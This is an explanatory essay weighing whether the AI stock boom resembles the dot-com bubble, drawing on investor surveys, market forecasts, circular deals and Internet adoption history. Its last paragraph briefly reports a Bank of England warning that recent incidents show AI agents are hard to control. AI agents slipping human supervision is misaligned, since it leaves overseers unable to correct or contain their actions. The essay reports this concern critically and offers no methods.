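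Those who see a difference between the AI and dot-com booms stress profits. Phoenix's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that gives arguments on both sides, points out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon can pay for much of their AI investment from established businesses, whereas many dot-coms depended on selling more shares. These companies could also delay projects if AI earned less than they hoped. Investors also seemed calmer. About three years after ChatGPT's launch, Ahmed, a financial journalist, noted that 38% of individual investors in a weekly American poll were optimistic about shares, compared with 75% in January 2000.

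However, strong profits do not rule out a crash. In June 2026 the research firm Capital Economics accepted that earnings had supported the AI boom but thought investors' expectations had become unrealistic (Fortune, 2026). It predicted that the S&P 500 would end the year at 8,250 and then fall to 6,500 by the end of 2027. The index stood at 7,404 on December 1 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026). *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) describes research that concludes a severe fall is possible whether or not today's prices are speculative, which is consistent with Pastor and Veronesi's view of the 1990s.

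The circular deals are the best reason to expect large losses, though most of the biggest companies can be expected to survive, mainly because of their profits. Neither the deals nor the profits are much help in predicting whether people will use AI. Internet use kept growing through the crash of 2000 to 2002, so a fall in AI shares would not be evidence that the public has changed its mind.

A crash could still affect AI users more than the dot-com crash affected Internet users. Most households online in 2000 paid for their own connections, while investors help pay for free chatbots. Cheap equipment might again outlast the companies that bought it, but AI chips become outdated within years, much sooner than fiber laid in 1999 did.

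### Questions about AI that adoption cannot answer

The Internet's history is evidence about how people respond to a new technology, not about how capable AI will become. Surveys of chatbot users cannot predict what researchers will build, just as surveys of browser users in 1995 could not have predicted the speed of later modems. More capable systems could increase adoption, however, because people may find uses for them that they cannot imagine now. Estimates of maximum adoption based on today's chatbots could therefore prove too low, as estimates based on desktop computers did for the Internet.

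Wide adoption also does not show that a technology is safe or good for people, as the spread of cigarettes demonstrates. A worker may save two hours a week with a program that gives customers wrong answers, and a survey of time saved would record only the two hours. AI can also harm people who never use it. The Bank of England warns that advances in AI are increasing the risk of cyberattacks on the financial system, and that recent incidents show how hard it is to control AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Judging those dangers requires testing the systems and recording the harm they do.
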